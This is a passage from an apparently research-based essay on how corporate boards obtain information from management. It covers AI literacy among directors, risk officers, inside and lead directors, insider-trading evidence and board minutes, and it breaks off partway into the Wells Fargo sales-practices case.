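None of these studies measured data breaches, product recalls or accidents. Accounting fraud is the nearest case among their outcomes, because executives conceal it and it takes training to recognise. But a financial expert on an audit committee has the help of published accounting rules, an outside auditor and the threat of prosecution for executives who falsify the accounts. A software security specialist who joins a hospital chain's board may have no equivalent of any of these. The specialist might notice that a report on protected computers leaves out the infusion pumps, which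 are also connected to the network, but would first have to know how many pumps there are. In 2025, Ma and colleagues still listed the role of financial experts in information technology audits as a subject for future research.

Technical outcomes are also hard to study. Suppose a hospital chain suffers ten intrusions a year and notices four of them. A new director with security expertise cuts the number to five and persuades management to install better detection, so the company notices four of the five. The record shows four intrusions a year both before and after the appointment, and a researcher would conclude that the director made no difference.

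Serious accidents are easier to notice but rare. If 1% of companies have one each year and an expert director halves that rate, then to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need roughly 4,700 company-years with an expert and as many without. Badolato and colleagues had a large enough sample for this kind of comparison because every listed company publishes accounts. An industry with a dozen companies would take centuries to produce enough data. Researchers studying rare technical disasters will probably have to rely on detailed inquiries into single cases.

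### What directors know about AI

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that most directors, by their own account, know little about AI. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* collects several of these surveys. Two-thirds of directors told the accounting firm EY that their boards did not know enough about AI. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported that 23% of directors described themselves as fluent in AI, while the share of large listed companies disclosing AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. Another survey found that 26% of boards discussed AI at every meeting.

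Similarly, 66% of directors in a Deloitte survey, reported in Monday 8AM's *AI in the Boardroom*, said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* (2026) cites a poll in which only 22% of public company directors said their board had adopted formal policies on overseeing AI. Another 60% had discussed the matter or planned to.

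All these figures are self-assessments, and someone who has read a few articles may feel more fluent than a researcher who knows what the articles left out. The figures also come mainly from companies that use AI, not from the few that develop the most capable systems. Claims of expertise are becoming more common. Mentions of AI in directors' qualifications rose from 26% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, according to EY figures reproduced in State of AI's *Board Fiduciary Duty in the AI Era*. The experience with audit committees is a reason not to treat these descriptions as a measure of knowledge.

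There is little evidence that AI knowledge on a board improves anything. Monday 8AM reports a 2025 MIT study in which companies with "AI-savvy" boards had a return on equity (annual profit divided by shareholders' capital) 10.9 percentage points above that of their peers, while companies without such boards were 3.8 points below their industry's average. A few directors who meet seven times a year are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Profitable technology companies probably find it easier to recruit people who know about AI. Return on equity also does not measure whether a board could recognise a dangerous system.

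### Does a board need an AI expert?

Some commentators nevertheless want boards to appoint an AI specialist, according to The D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* (2026). Boardsi's *Most Boards Were Built for a Pre-AI World* argues that sound procedures will not be enough, because regulators will expect boards to show that they understood the risks. It argues that the board's membership must show this competence, but does not argue that every director should be a technologist. Boardsi recruits directors, so it would gain if boards appointed AI specialists.

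In *Board Oversight of AI*, published in April 2026, lawyers at the firm Debevoise & Plimpton make the opposing case (Gesser, Juergens and Regner, 2026). They point out that few people have both deep knowledge of AI and the other qualities a listed company needs in a director. They argue that very few companies depend on AI so heavily that they need an expert on the board, and that appointing one would invite questions about why there is no expert on cybersecurity or political risk. The other directors might also defer to the specialist and stop learning about AI themselves. Many candidates would have investments in AI companies or business ties to suppliers.

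The concern about conflicts of interest is the best supported. Commercial bankers understood corporate finance, but their presence on boards seems to have helped their own banks more than the shareholders. An AI specialist who owns shares in a supplier could similarly steer a company to favor that supplier, perhaps while sincerely believing it was the right choice for the company.

Candidates are also scarce, and Bloomberg Government reports that boards have trouble recruiting specialists. When the SEC met the same objection in 2003, it widened its definition of an expert, and companies could then comply by naming people whom investors did not regard as useful experts. A loose definition of an AI expert could likewise let boards name a director whose only relevant experience was approving the purchase of an AI product.

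The argument about deference is plausible but less well tested. It resembles Harris and Raviv's point that each outside director has less reason to study a company if somebody else will do it. The SEC tried to prevent this by stating that naming an expert does not relieve the other committee members of their duties. But if nobody on a board understands a subject, the board defers to management instead.

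Gesser and colleagues propose that directors rely on executives and outside advisers, supported by training and regular reports. They note that under the law of Delaware, where many American companies are registered, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on officers and on experts chosen with reasonable care. This protects directors from liability for damages but doesn't make the officers' reports more complete. Corporate Board Member's *5 Reasons Your Board Doesn't Need An AI Specialist* also recommends general AI literacy, and it recommends holding the chief executive accountable for AI instead of leaving it to the technology staff. That makes responsibility clearer but leaves the board dependent on the chief executive for the facts.

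The CLS Blue Sky Blog article, whose authors include an executive recruiter and the founder of an institute that advises boards on AI, proposes dividing AI oversight among existing committees. It describes a "clueless board" that leaves AI to the technology chief and receives a sanitised two-page update every quarter. General AI literacy would help directors understand the update, but they would need more than that to work out which test results had been left out.

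An expert on the board might improve management's reports without finding anything wrong, because in Gregor and Michaeli's model directors receive fuller reports when they can investigate more easily. This benefit depends on the expert having access to the company's staff and data, and on executives believing the expert would use it. The evidence on audit committees suggests that executives would believe this if the committee had enough standing to confront them.

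Gesser and colleagues say that these difficulties should not stop a company from appointing a candidate who has relevant experience and the other qualities of a good director. They claim that few companies need an AI expert on the board, but companies whose business is AI could be among those few. A retailer that buys a forecasting tool can hire a consultant to examine it. At a company developing a new and more capable model, the people who understand the model best are mostly employees, and an outside specialist is likely to have worked for or invested in a competitor, or to hope for a job at one.

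## 2008 to 2026: sources of information that bypass the chief executive

An expert on the board can interpret what management reports but may not discover what management omits. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, researchers asked whether boards do better when some of their information comes from people other than the chief executive.

Boards already had two such sources, internal auditors and staff hotlines. Internal auditors are employees who test the company's own controls and records, and they can speak to the audit committee in private. But executives who influence their budgets and promotions can discourage awkward findings. Staff hotlines, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required audit committees to provide for complaints about accounting, reveal only problems that somebody has noticed and dares to report.

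### Risk officers and their reporting lines

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) opens with a remark by Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, that senior managers at some financial firms had not realised how exposed their firms were to risky American mortgages. Some of the exposure was on the firms' own books, some in separate vehicles and some in complex securities. A board would have learned little about the exposure even by questioning these managers closely, because the managers did not know its extent.

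A chief risk officer's job is to add up related risks from across the company. Suppose a bank's lending department holds $2 billion of home loans, a trading desk holds $1 billion of securities backed by similar loans, and the bank has promised to rescue a fund that owns $3 billion more. Each manager may consider their own share safe. The risk officer reports that a fall in house prices would threaten all $6 billion at once, and compares the total with the limit the board has approved.

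The reporting line of a bank's risk officer determines who sees the officer's report first, and often who can promote or dismiss the officer. A chief executive who wants the bank to grow may ask for a milder draft before the directors see it, but an officer who reports to the board can warn the directors directly. As Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) explain in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, most banks before the crisis had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief and had no influence on strategy.

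Aebi and colleagues looked at risk officers' reporting lines at 85 large American banks in 2006 and compared the banks' shareholder returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Shareholders in the average bank lost 26%. Compared with otherwise similar banks, returns were about 24 percentage points higher at the seven banks where the risk officer reported to the board and about 28 points lower at the six where the officer reported to the chief executive.

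That gap is probably far too large for a reporting line to have caused. It depends on thirteen banks, in a model that also adjusts for fourteen other characteristics, so one more collapse or survival among them could change it substantially. The reporting lines date from before the crisis, so the losses cannot have caused them. But a cautious bank may both lend carefully and give its risk officer access to the board, and Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no instrument to address this.

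Other arrangements helped less than reformers had hoped. Including the risk officer among a bank's top executives made no measurable difference to returns. Banks with a risk committee did worse than banks without one unless the committee met often. Having a committee lowered returns by an estimated 31 points, and each meeting in the year offset about 5 of those points, so a committee had to meet seven times for the bank to do better than one without a committee, while the average committee met four times.

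Ellul and Yerramilli had more data but did not record reporting lines. They scored risk management at 72 of the 100 largest American bank holding companies for each year from 1994 to 2009. A bank scored higher if it had a risk officer, if that person was an executive officer and one of the bank's five best-paid people, and if the risk officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if an independent director on its risk committee had worked in finance and if the committee met more often than average.

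Their main outcome was tail risk, which they measured as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5% lower tail risk the following year when they compared different banks, and 13% lower when they compared each bank with itself over time. The average loss on those days would then be between 4.1% and 4.4%, compared with the overall average of 4.7%. This effect is modest, and easier to believe than the 52-point gap between two reporting lines.

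Comparing a bank with itself over time removes any lasting difference in its attitude to risk, but a bank that becomes more cautious may cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by predicting each bank's score from changes at other banks of similar size, and the result held. However, the link between higher scores and smaller holdings of risky mortgage securities during the crisis disappeared once they allowed more fully for bank size. That link would have been the most direct sign that somebody had seen the danger.

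They also separated the risk officer's standing from the quality of the board's risk committee. During the crisis, lower tail risk was associated mainly with a better committee, and higher profits with a more powerful officer. A warning may do little good unless directors meet often enough to hear it and know enough about finance to understand it. Aebi and colleagues also caution that strong risk management may reduce returns in normal years. A board that wants those returns can overrule a risk officer who has told it everything.

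### When the law required risk officers

The banks in these studies had chosen their own arrangements. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limited that choice by requiring listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee with an independent chair and at least one risk expert. Those with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee.

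Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues used the law as a natural experiment in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019). They compared the change in risk at banks that had no risk committee or risk officer when the Act passed with the change at large banks that already complied. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it. This is a more direct test than the one based on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because a bank without a risk committee had to create one, whereas many companies could comply with Sarbanes-Oxley without changing the membership of the full board.

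Neither the committees nor the risk officers reduced risk. The researchers later extended their data to 2018 and summarised the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). They ran 120 versions of the analysis, using five measures of risk. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, roughly what chance alone would produce, and significantly higher in 14%. The other 83% showed no clear effect.

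Some banks may have treated the requirement as a nuisance and appointed risk officers without giving them any power. That would reconcile this result with Ellul and Yerramilli's, since they measured the strength of risk management, and by their broad definition every bank in their sample had a risk officer by 2008. The experiment also provides little evidence about officers who report only to the board, because the law required two reporting lines. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also could not tell from public filings whether officers really had both. Even so, regulators cannot count on making directors better informed by requiring a new post.

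Appointing a risk officer may even do harm. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues) found that banks that did so went on to use more derivatives, contracts that can multiply losses as well as protect against them. Pernell and co-authors attribute this to moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to act less responsibly afterwards.

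### Other executives on the board

When the chief executive is the only insider at a board meeting, nobody else present can contradict his or her answers about the company from direct knowledge. If the head of manufacturing is also a director, the outside directors can ask that person how the new plant is running. The chief executive also has to describe the plant knowing that someone else at the table has seen it.

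Boumosleh and Reeb (2009), in *Inside directors, managerial competition, and the asymmetric information problem*, argue that having other insiders on the board weakens the chief executive's role as gatekeeper of information. They found more insiders on boards where outsiders had more trouble learning about the company. A higher proportion of insiders was associated with lower pay and less influence for the chief executive, but each additional insider was associated with a smaller difference than the last. These findings do not directly measure what the outside directors heard. A better-informed board could explain the chief executive's lower pay and influence, but a chief executive who was already weak might also have had to accept more colleagues on the board.

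Research on boards where the chief executive is the only insider supports the same conclusion. Zorn, Shropshire and colleagues (2017), in *Home Alone*, found that S&P 1500 companies with such boards had more financial misconduct, worse performance and excessive pay for the chief executive. Wright State University, where one of the researchers worked, reported that these chief executives were paid an average of $4.7 million, or 82%, more than the company's size, industry and other characteristics would predict. The sample covered 1,638 companies from 2003 to 2014. The harm was smaller where stock analysts and large investors provided outside scrutiny, as one would expect if other insiders would have given the board information. However, a domineering chief executive might both arrange to be the only insider and cause the misconduct.

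Executives who sit on their own company's board can inform the other directors but may be afraid to, because the chief executive usually controls their pay and promotion. Jensen wanted them off the board for that reason. In *Are All Inside Directors the Same?*, Masulis and Mobbs studied inside directors with less to fear, those who also held an independent seat on another company's board. These executives have a reputation outside the company and can more easily find another job. They are also plausible replacements for the chief executive, and Mobbs found in separate work that they were more likely than other insiders to get the post.

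The data cover 2,137 companies from 1997 to 2006. About a tenth of the inside directors held a seat on another company's board. Companies with such a director had operating performance 1.32 percentage points higher than companies whose insiders had no outside seats, and their market value was 8.8% higher relative to the book value of their assets. They also made better acquisitions and corrected overstated earnings less often. The advantage was larger where outsiders found monitoring harder. Boards shed insiders after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the share of companies with these executives on the board hardly changed, so directors seem to have valued them.

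Talent could also explain these findings, since other companies invite able executives onto their boards, and able executives improve results whether or not they tell the outside directors anything. Masulis and Mobbs reply that talent alone would help all companies equally, whereas they expected and found a larger benefit at companies where inside knowledge matters most. But a talented executive may also be worth more at a complicated company, so this reply is not conclusive. The fall in restatements is better evidence that these insiders helped the board monitor management. The number of useful outside seats is also limited. Share prices rose when an insider took a first independent seat elsewhere but fell when he or she took a third, presumably because investors thought the executive would be too busy.

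An insider who hopes to succeed the chief executive may also have a motive to mislead, because that person gains when the directors think badly of the current one. The directors should check such an insider's warnings as they would check the chief executive's assurances.

### Lead independent directors

When the chief executive also chairs the board, a lead independent director can take over some of the chair's powers. This outside director typically reviews and approves the agenda, chairs meetings that executives do not attend, and carries messages between the other outside directors and the chief executive. *Sharing the lead* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2017) reports research by Matthew Semadeni and co-authors that describes the post as a compromise in which the chief executive remains chair but shares power.

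Meetings without executives let directors share doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. Letting a lead director approve the agenda is a weaker remedy, because the director can add only subjects he or she already suspects are important.

Afzali, Athanasakou and Terjesen (2024), in *Lead Independent Directors and Internal Information Environment*, tested whether companies with a lead director have better internal information. They studied listed American companies outside the financial sector from 2001 to 2019. Because internal information can't be observed directly, they used four signs of it: the accuracy of management's earnings forecasts, the precision of those forecasts, how soon after the period ended the company announced its earnings, and whether its internal controls were free of serious weaknesses. Companies with a lead director did better on all four, and the link was stronger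 if that director was a financial expert or sat on the audit committee.

The link remained when Afzali and colleagues compared companies with themselves over time, so it is less likely to be explained simply by well-run companies appointing lead directors more often. An accurate forecast shows only that management knew what was coming, though, so the measures are a poor guide to what information reached the board. Afzali and colleagues suggest that lead directors help by challenging the assumptions behind forecasts and speeding up reviews, but their data do not include those conversations.

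The way a lead director is selected can also undermine the role. Li (2024), in *Antecedents of Lead Director Selection*, finds that social ties to the chief executive can influence who gets the post, and warns that some companies may adopt it only for show. Even an independent-minded lead director can limit what other directors learn. If the other outside directors leave all contact with management to the lead director, they receive a summary of what the chief executive chose to tell that person.

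### A staff for the board

All these channels depend on people who have another job or can give only a few hours a month. Some legal scholars have therefore proposed giving directors full-time help. Nicola Sharpe argues in *Informational Autonomy in the Boardroom* (2013) that replacing the chair or adding independent directors achieves little while the board still relies on managers for information. She says a board needs informational autonomy, the ability to obtain and use information without depending on the people it oversees.

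In *Board 3.0* (2019), Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon propose that some directors form a strategy review committee with its own analysts. The title refers to two earlier models, boards of advisers (1.0) and the boards of independent monitors that replaced them (2.0). They think today's monitors have too little information, support and motivation to judge a large company's strategy. Directors on the committee would spend far more time on the company, and their pay would be tied to its long-term share price. The other directors would continue to handle audit, pay and legal compliance. If management proposed a $2 billion acquisition, the analysts could build their own forecast and compare the acquisition with buying only part of the target, an option that management may have left out of the board papers.

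Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson would go further and let shareholders elect a firm instead of individual directors. *Boards-R-Us* (2014) calls such firms board service providers. A provider could send an engineer to one meeting and a tax specialist to the next, and spread its staff costs over many clients. Its reputation would depend on its work for all of them. But it would also want to keep its contracts. Auditors have the same incentive, and Arthur Andersen's failure to make Waste Management correct its accounts shows that a large professional firm does not always stand up to a client.

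Neither design has been properly tested at large listed companies. Delaware law requires every director to be a natural person, so a company registered there cannot elect a provider. Gilson and Gordon took their model from private equity firms, which buy whole companies and put their own people on the boards, supported by the firm's analysts. But as the owner, a private equity firm can also replace the chief executive at once, so its success would not show that analysts alone are enough. Since 2002, American audit committees have had the power to hire advisers at the company's expense, but an adviser hired for a particular problem can start only after somebody has noticed it. Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, had wanted to go further, and resigned from the board of the airline TWA in 1972 after it rejected his proposal for a committee of outside directors with its own experts.

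Cost is a serious objection only for smaller companies. In a hypothetical case, eight analysts at $300,000 a year each would cost $2.4 million a year. That is about 0.01% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but nearly 5% for one with sales of $50 million.

A greater danger is that the analysts become a second management. They may develop their own strategy, and directors who backed it will find it hard to judge the results impartially. If the strategy fails, the executives can fairly say it was not theirs. Analysts may also exaggerate problems to prove that the board needs them, or play problems down if they hope for a job with the executives they are checking.

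Executives might also tell the board less, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts when directors become more likely to intervene. How much that matters depends on what the analysts can find out on their own. Analysts who work only from the board papers can explain a report and perhaps notice that a figure is inconsistent with last year's, but management still decides which facts they see. If the analysts can question employees and examine company records without the chief executive's permission, executives gain less by withholding a fact, because the analysts may find it anyway.

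## 2010 to 2024: measuring what outside directors know and do

Studies of board expertise, risk officers and lead directors inferred what directors knew from indirect signs such as fraud, pay and forecast accuracy. Economists have also tried to measure this knowledge more directly, using directors' trades in their own company's shares and board minutes.

### Share trades as a test of knowledge

A director who knows that good news is coming can earn an abnormal return by buying shares before other investors hear it. American directors may trade their own company's shares, but not on important information that isn't public, and they must report their trades to the SEC.

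In *What Do Independent Directors Know?*, Ravina and Sapienza (2010) used these reports to test the investor Warren Buffett's frequent complaint that executives withhold information from independent directors. The records cover about 528,000 trades by 94,000 people at 10,654 companies from 1986 to 2003. Executives made 305,349 of the trades, independent directors made 196,211, and outside directors who owned more than 10% of the company made the rest.

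The basic comparison was

abnormal return = a + bD + company effect

where D is 1 if the buyer is an independent director and 0 if the buyer is an executive. The term a measures how far executives beat the market, and b measures how far independent directors fell behind executives at the same company. The results for purchases were:

| Trading days after purchase | Executives' abnormal return | Independent directors' abnormal return |
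|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.22% | 3.72% |
| 60 | 6.52% | 5.56% |
| 90 | 7.92% | 6.91% |
| 180 | 12.10% | 9.98% |

Independent directors earned more than four-fifths of what executives earned over each of these periods. Both groups tended to buy after the price had fallen. They seem to have known something about timing and not just been hunting for bargains, because Ravina and Sapienza found in an earlier version of the analysis that they would have earned much less by buying twenty trading days sooner. When the researchers stopped controlling for company, the gap between the two groups' returns after 180 days grew from 2.12 to 4.78 percentage points, apparently because independent directors bought more often at companies where returns were lower.

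The results cover only directors and executives who traded. About half of the independent directors at these companies traded in a given year, and those who felt badly informed may have chosen not to. The measure also assumes that executives' profits reflect everything they know. Executives cut back their trading around quarterly results more than directors did, perhaps for fear of breaking the law, so they may have left more of their knowledge unused. Either effect would make directors look better informed, relative to executives, than they were.

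### Where the gap is wider

Ravina and Sapienza graded companies by an index that counts the provisions restricting shareholders' rights. At the best-governed companies, neither executives nor independent directors clearly beat the market, and there was no gap between them. At the worst-governed, executives earned about 21% and independent directors about 6 points less. This fits the idea that weak governance lets executives keep more information to themselves. But directors did slightly better than executives at companies with an index of 13, even though executives led by 6.85 points at those with 12 and by 6.10 at those with 14 or more. The absence of a gap at the best-governed companies also doesn't prove that their directors were well informed, because everyone there may have refrained from trading on what they knew.

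The gap was also wide at companies whose share prices had been most volatile in the previous year. At the most volatile 25% of companies, executives earned 31.78% on the shares they bought, and independent directors earned 26.87%. Independent directors at these companies knew a lot that the market did not, but less than management did.

Committee work might explain how directors learn. Ravina and Sapienza report that independent directors on the audit committee earned an additional 1.89%. That estimate covers only directors who met a stricter test of independence. Its standard error is 5.89 points, so on its own it is compatible with no advantage. Directors who missed more than a quarter of their meetings tended to earn less, but the difference was not statistically significant over every period.

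Committee membership also provides a test of a more cynical explanation, that executives give directors valuable tips in return for leniency. If so, members of the compensation committee should get the best tips, since they set executives' pay. The committee's strictly independent members earned about 18 points less than executives did. Its other outside members earned more than executives, but chance could explain the difference. The evidence therefore leans towards directors learning through their work, but it is not conclusive.

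### Selling before bad news

Executives have more reason to tell the board about a new contract than about a failing product. Directors who profit from buying company shares may therefore be well informed only when things are going well. Sales are harder to interpret because people also sell to spread their risks or pay for a house. On average, neither executives' nor directors' sales beat the market.

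Ravina and Sapienza looked at sales in the 120 trading days before a company's sharpest one-day price falls, which averaged 7.34%. Over 180 trading days, independent directors who sold beat the market by 3.3% to 4.1%, and executives by 3.4% to 5.1%. In about 243,000 cases only independent directors had sold, so they were not just copying executives. However, the test selects sales by what happened afterwards, so it also includes directors who sold at random and happened to avoid a fall.

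Earnings restatements provide a better test because insiders may see them coming. Ravina and Sapienza examined 339 sales within 40 trading days of a restatement. Executives earned about four percentage points more than the market over 180 days, and independent directors did about as well. The 40-day window extends past the announcement, so some sellers were acting on public news.

If independent directors did foresee the restatements, the shareholders who bought their shares did not benefit from that knowledge. *Are outside director trades informative?* raises a similar concern about acquisitions. Outside directors tended to sell before poor deals and buy before good ones. Share-price gains on the announcement were 22% lower when they had sold beforehand and 41% higher when they had bought. More of them appeared to trade opportunistically at companies with powerful chief executives. Some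 may have opposed a bad deal and lost the vote, but others may have sold because it was easier than confronting the chief executive.

### What directors learn before a meeting

If board papers tell outside directors something that executives already know, the outsiders' trades should be most profitable just before a meeting.

Testing this requires the dates of board meetings, which companies rarely publish. Kim, in *Information Disclosure and Insider Trading Around Board Meetings*, found some in company by-laws, which occasionally set a fixed schedule, such as the third Tuesday of each month. This early version of the paper covered just over 100 listed American companies from 1996 to 2013. The companies were three times as likely to release news on the day of a board meeting as on other days.

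The final version of *Outside Directors' Insider Trading Around Board Meetings* (Kim and Oh, 2024) found that outside directors made larger and more profitable purchases in the days before a meeting than at other times. The profits came soon after the purchases and were linked to news the company then released. Inside directors showed no such pattern, though they could also buy just before a meeting, so the clustering of news around meetings cannot by itself explain why only outside directors did better then.

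The most likely source is the material that management sends out in advance. Kim and Oh did not have these papers, so telephone calls before the meeting may also have contributed, and companies that write their meeting dates into their by-laws may be unusual. Even so, the result suggests that directors read their board papers and learn something from them.

It also suggests how much directors depend on those papers, because their advantage over other investors is larger when management sends them information. Profitable trades cannot show whether the papers were complete. If management reports a large new order but omits a fault in the product, a director who buys shares because of the order will still look well informed when the company announces the order.

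### The minutes of eleven companies

*What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses a year of uncensored minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. The minutes, from 2007 to 2009, record what each person said at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. Schwartz-Ziv classified all 2,459 items by subject and by what the board did about them.

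| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| The subject was supervisory, such as audit or the accounts | 67% of items |
| Management presented only one option | 99% of items |
| The board voted wholly or partly against the chief executive | 2.5% of decisions |
| The vote was not unanimous | 3.3% of decisions |
| The board asked for more information or an update | 8% of items |
| The board took an initiative of its own | 8.1% of items |
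| The board did at least one of these: opposed the chief executive, asked for information or took an initiative | 63% of meetings |

Accounts of the study differ on two figures. The study covered eleven companies, but *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012), a summary by the NBER, the research organisation that circulated the first draft, refers to nine. That number may come from the draft, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in which nine of the eleven companies supplied committee minutes as well as board minutes, and nine were wholly state-owned. The draft's abstract states that boards disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time, but its tables give 2.5% for that and 3.3% for votes that were not unanimous. The published version uses 2.5%.

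The supervisory share overstates how closely the boards watched management, because it includes formalities such as approving the minutes of the last meeting and choosing someone to chair the current one. About a fifth of the supervisory items were formalities. Only 1% of all items concerned strategy.

The most striking result is the number of options boards were given. Jensen had claimed that chief executives almost always set the agenda, and in these minutes they nearly always determined the board's options as well. One chief executive had to replace a major strategic partner, negotiated with several candidates, picked one and told the board afterwards. The directors voted only on the legal documents, two meetings later.

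Directors did not always want to choose between alternatives, however. When another board had to decide between two sets of assumptions for its accounts, a choice that would greatly affect the results, the directors refused and told the parties to agree on one. They took a position only after the dispute had lasted for months. Directors who asked for alternatives usually wanted management to say which it preferred.

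The directors rarely opposed management, perhaps because they were deferential or perhaps because they had settled their objections before the vote. The minutes contain examples of both. Two boards thought their company's proposed annual budget was much too large. One demanded a new budget with deep cuts. At the other, the chief executive said that interference would come close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the original budget.

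The 63% figure also needs some care. Boards took one of the active steps on 19.2% of items, and a meeting covered about six items. If active steps were scattered at random, the share of meetings with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.192)⁶ ≈ 0.72

or 72%. Most meetings therefore included an active step mainly because they covered several subjects. On four items out of five, the board listened or approved and did nothing more.

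Asking for information could make a difference, as two requests to approve costly early-retirement plans show. At one company, the chief executive gave a single total without explaining which costs it included, and the board approved the plan almost at once. At the other, the directors received detailed costs, asked who would qualify and which professions the company would recruit from, and approved the plan only at the next meeting, once they had the answers. Boards varied widely in how often they asked for more information, from 1% of items at the least inquisitive company to 21% at the most inquisitive.

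In one case, a chief executive was good at launching projects but poor at running daily operations. The operating figures he regularly reported to the board grew worse and worse, and eventually he stopped reporting them. After many months the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person for the job, and some told him so. He found a post elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution. The directors could notice that the figures were missing only because they had received them before.

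Four of the companies changed chief executive during the year or were about to. In two of them, the board had forced the departure, and outsiders could not have known this. Studies that rely on public announcements therefore probably understate how often boards force out chief executives.

These boards were unusual. Ministers appointed the directors, who received between $185 and $350 a meeting, and the law barred the chief executive, who attended nearly every meeting, from being a director. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. The minutes also leave out private conversations. But they are consistent with the older interviews on the main points, and they do not depend on what directors remember or are willing to admit.

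### Two readings of the same boards

Outside directors' trades suggest that they know a good deal, but board minutes show that they use little of this knowledge to oppose management. Scholars disagree about whether to expect more.

In *Are boards designed to fail?*, Boivie and co-authors concluded that even able and motivated directors are unlikely to monitor most large companies effectively month to month, and that some companies may be "too big to monitor" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2016). Three of them explained why in FM magazine's *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* (2016), drawing on almost 300 research articles. Their example was General Electric, which in 2015 had sales of $117 billion, more than 300,000 employees and businesses ranging from aircraft engines to water treatment. Its board met 13 times that year. A director who gave the company 300 hours would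 have had one hour for every $390 million of sales.

Boivie and co-authors still think boards are useful for giving advice and for concentrating briefly on one large matter, such as an acquisition or the replacement of a chief executive. The Israeli board that pushed out its chief executive after months of drift fits this description. The paper suggests using other mechanisms for continuous monitoring and putting a few more insiders back on boards. This division of labour still depends on information reaching directors, because they cannot concentrate on a matter until somebody alerts them to it.

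The evidence for some of their barriers is mixed. They count large board size as a barrier, but Ravina and Sapienza found that independent directors on large boards earned about as much as executives did on trades in their own companies' stock. In the Israeli minutes, boards with more directors present were more likely to ask for information and to disagree with the chief executive, but their members were also more likely to disagree with one another.

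Brennan, Kirwan and Redmond (2016), in *Accountability Processes in Boardrooms*, took nearly the opposite view, arguing that information asymmetry is a necessary condition for an effective board. Managers know many things that they have never put into words. When they face intelligent directors who lack that knowledge, they have to explain what they are doing and why. Suppose a factory manager has relied for years on a supplier that everyone in the plant considers safe. A director who asks why it is safe, which someone from the plant might never do, may discover that the belief rests on one inspection long ago.

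In *Information asymmetry is good for effective boards*, Kirwan, Redmond and Brennan (2017) told directors that they contribute "experienced" ignorance, meaning the questions of people who know business well but not the particular company. They were replying to commentators who complain that boards need more information.

The argument explains why a board of insiders could miss what an outsider would notice. But it comes from a conceptual model, and the researchers did not measure whether less informed boards do better. The Israeli evidence gives it limited support. One board's questions about the retirement plan brought out costs and criteria that its directors needed, but the other board knew just as little and approved a single unexplained figure. Directors' ignorance helps only if they ask questions and managers know the answers and are willing to give them.

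Two of the same scholars, Brennan and Redmond, had earlier observed in *How much should boards know?* (2013) that when governance fails, the non-executive directors almost always turn out not to have known what was going on. This observation is compatible with their later position if one separates reasoning from facts. Directors who do not share management's assumptions can test them usefully, but they cannot ask about an accident they have not heard of.

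### What a share price leaves out

Share trades measure knowledge that affects the value of a company, usually within months. A technical hazard can be serious and still hardly affect that value. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 200 chance each year of an explosion that would halve the company's worth. The expected annual loss is

0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025

or a quarter of one percent. Share prices at the companies in Ravina and Sapienza's sample typically moved by about 3% in a single day relative to the market. A director who alone knew about the hazard would have little to gain by selling, and in 199 years out of 200 the sale would look uninformed. Analysts' forecasts, the earlier stand-in for information cost, share this blind spot.

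Some hazards even raise the share price for a time. If the plant postpones $50 million of maintenance, this year's profit rises, and a director who reads about the saving can buy shares and make money. The director's trading record would look good whether or not he or she understood how much the delay had raised the risk of an explosion. The price also reflects only what the company expects to lose. If most of the harm would fall on people who live near the plant, and the company would never have to compensate them fully, the price leaves out most of that harm.

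The published figures from Israel do not show whether boards discussed safety, although the minutes themselves could. None of the 23 subject categories was safety, even though the eleven companies came from a group that included a railway, several ports and weapons makers. Any discussion of safety would have been counted under another heading, such as audit or regulation.

The comparison with executives can detect information that executives have and directors lack, but not information that executives never received. If site managers keep a hazard from the head office, executives and directors will both trade without knowing about it, and the measured gap between them will be zero.

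## 2017 to 2026: what inquiries and courts found boards had been told

After a scandal, investigators can sometimes learn what executives kept from a board by comparing the company's emails, test results and draft presentations with what the directors received. Researchers who study share trades or minutes can seldom learn this. One of the most detailed comparisons comes from the American bank Wells Fargo.

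### Wells Fargo and the missing total

Branch staff in Wells Fargo's Community Bank, a division run by Carrie Tolstedt, sold customers accounts they did not need and sometimes opened accounts without asking them. The staff were under pressure to meet sales targets that senior managers expected only half of the regions to reach. The main source for what the board learned is the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by the bank's independent directors, for which a law firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

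In May 2015 the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank. Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the board's risk committee, asked for a presentation on the lawsuit and its wider context. John Stumpf, the chief executive and chairman, read a draft and told the team that the committee would probably want more, including how many employees had lost their jobs over such violations and what percentage of staff that was.

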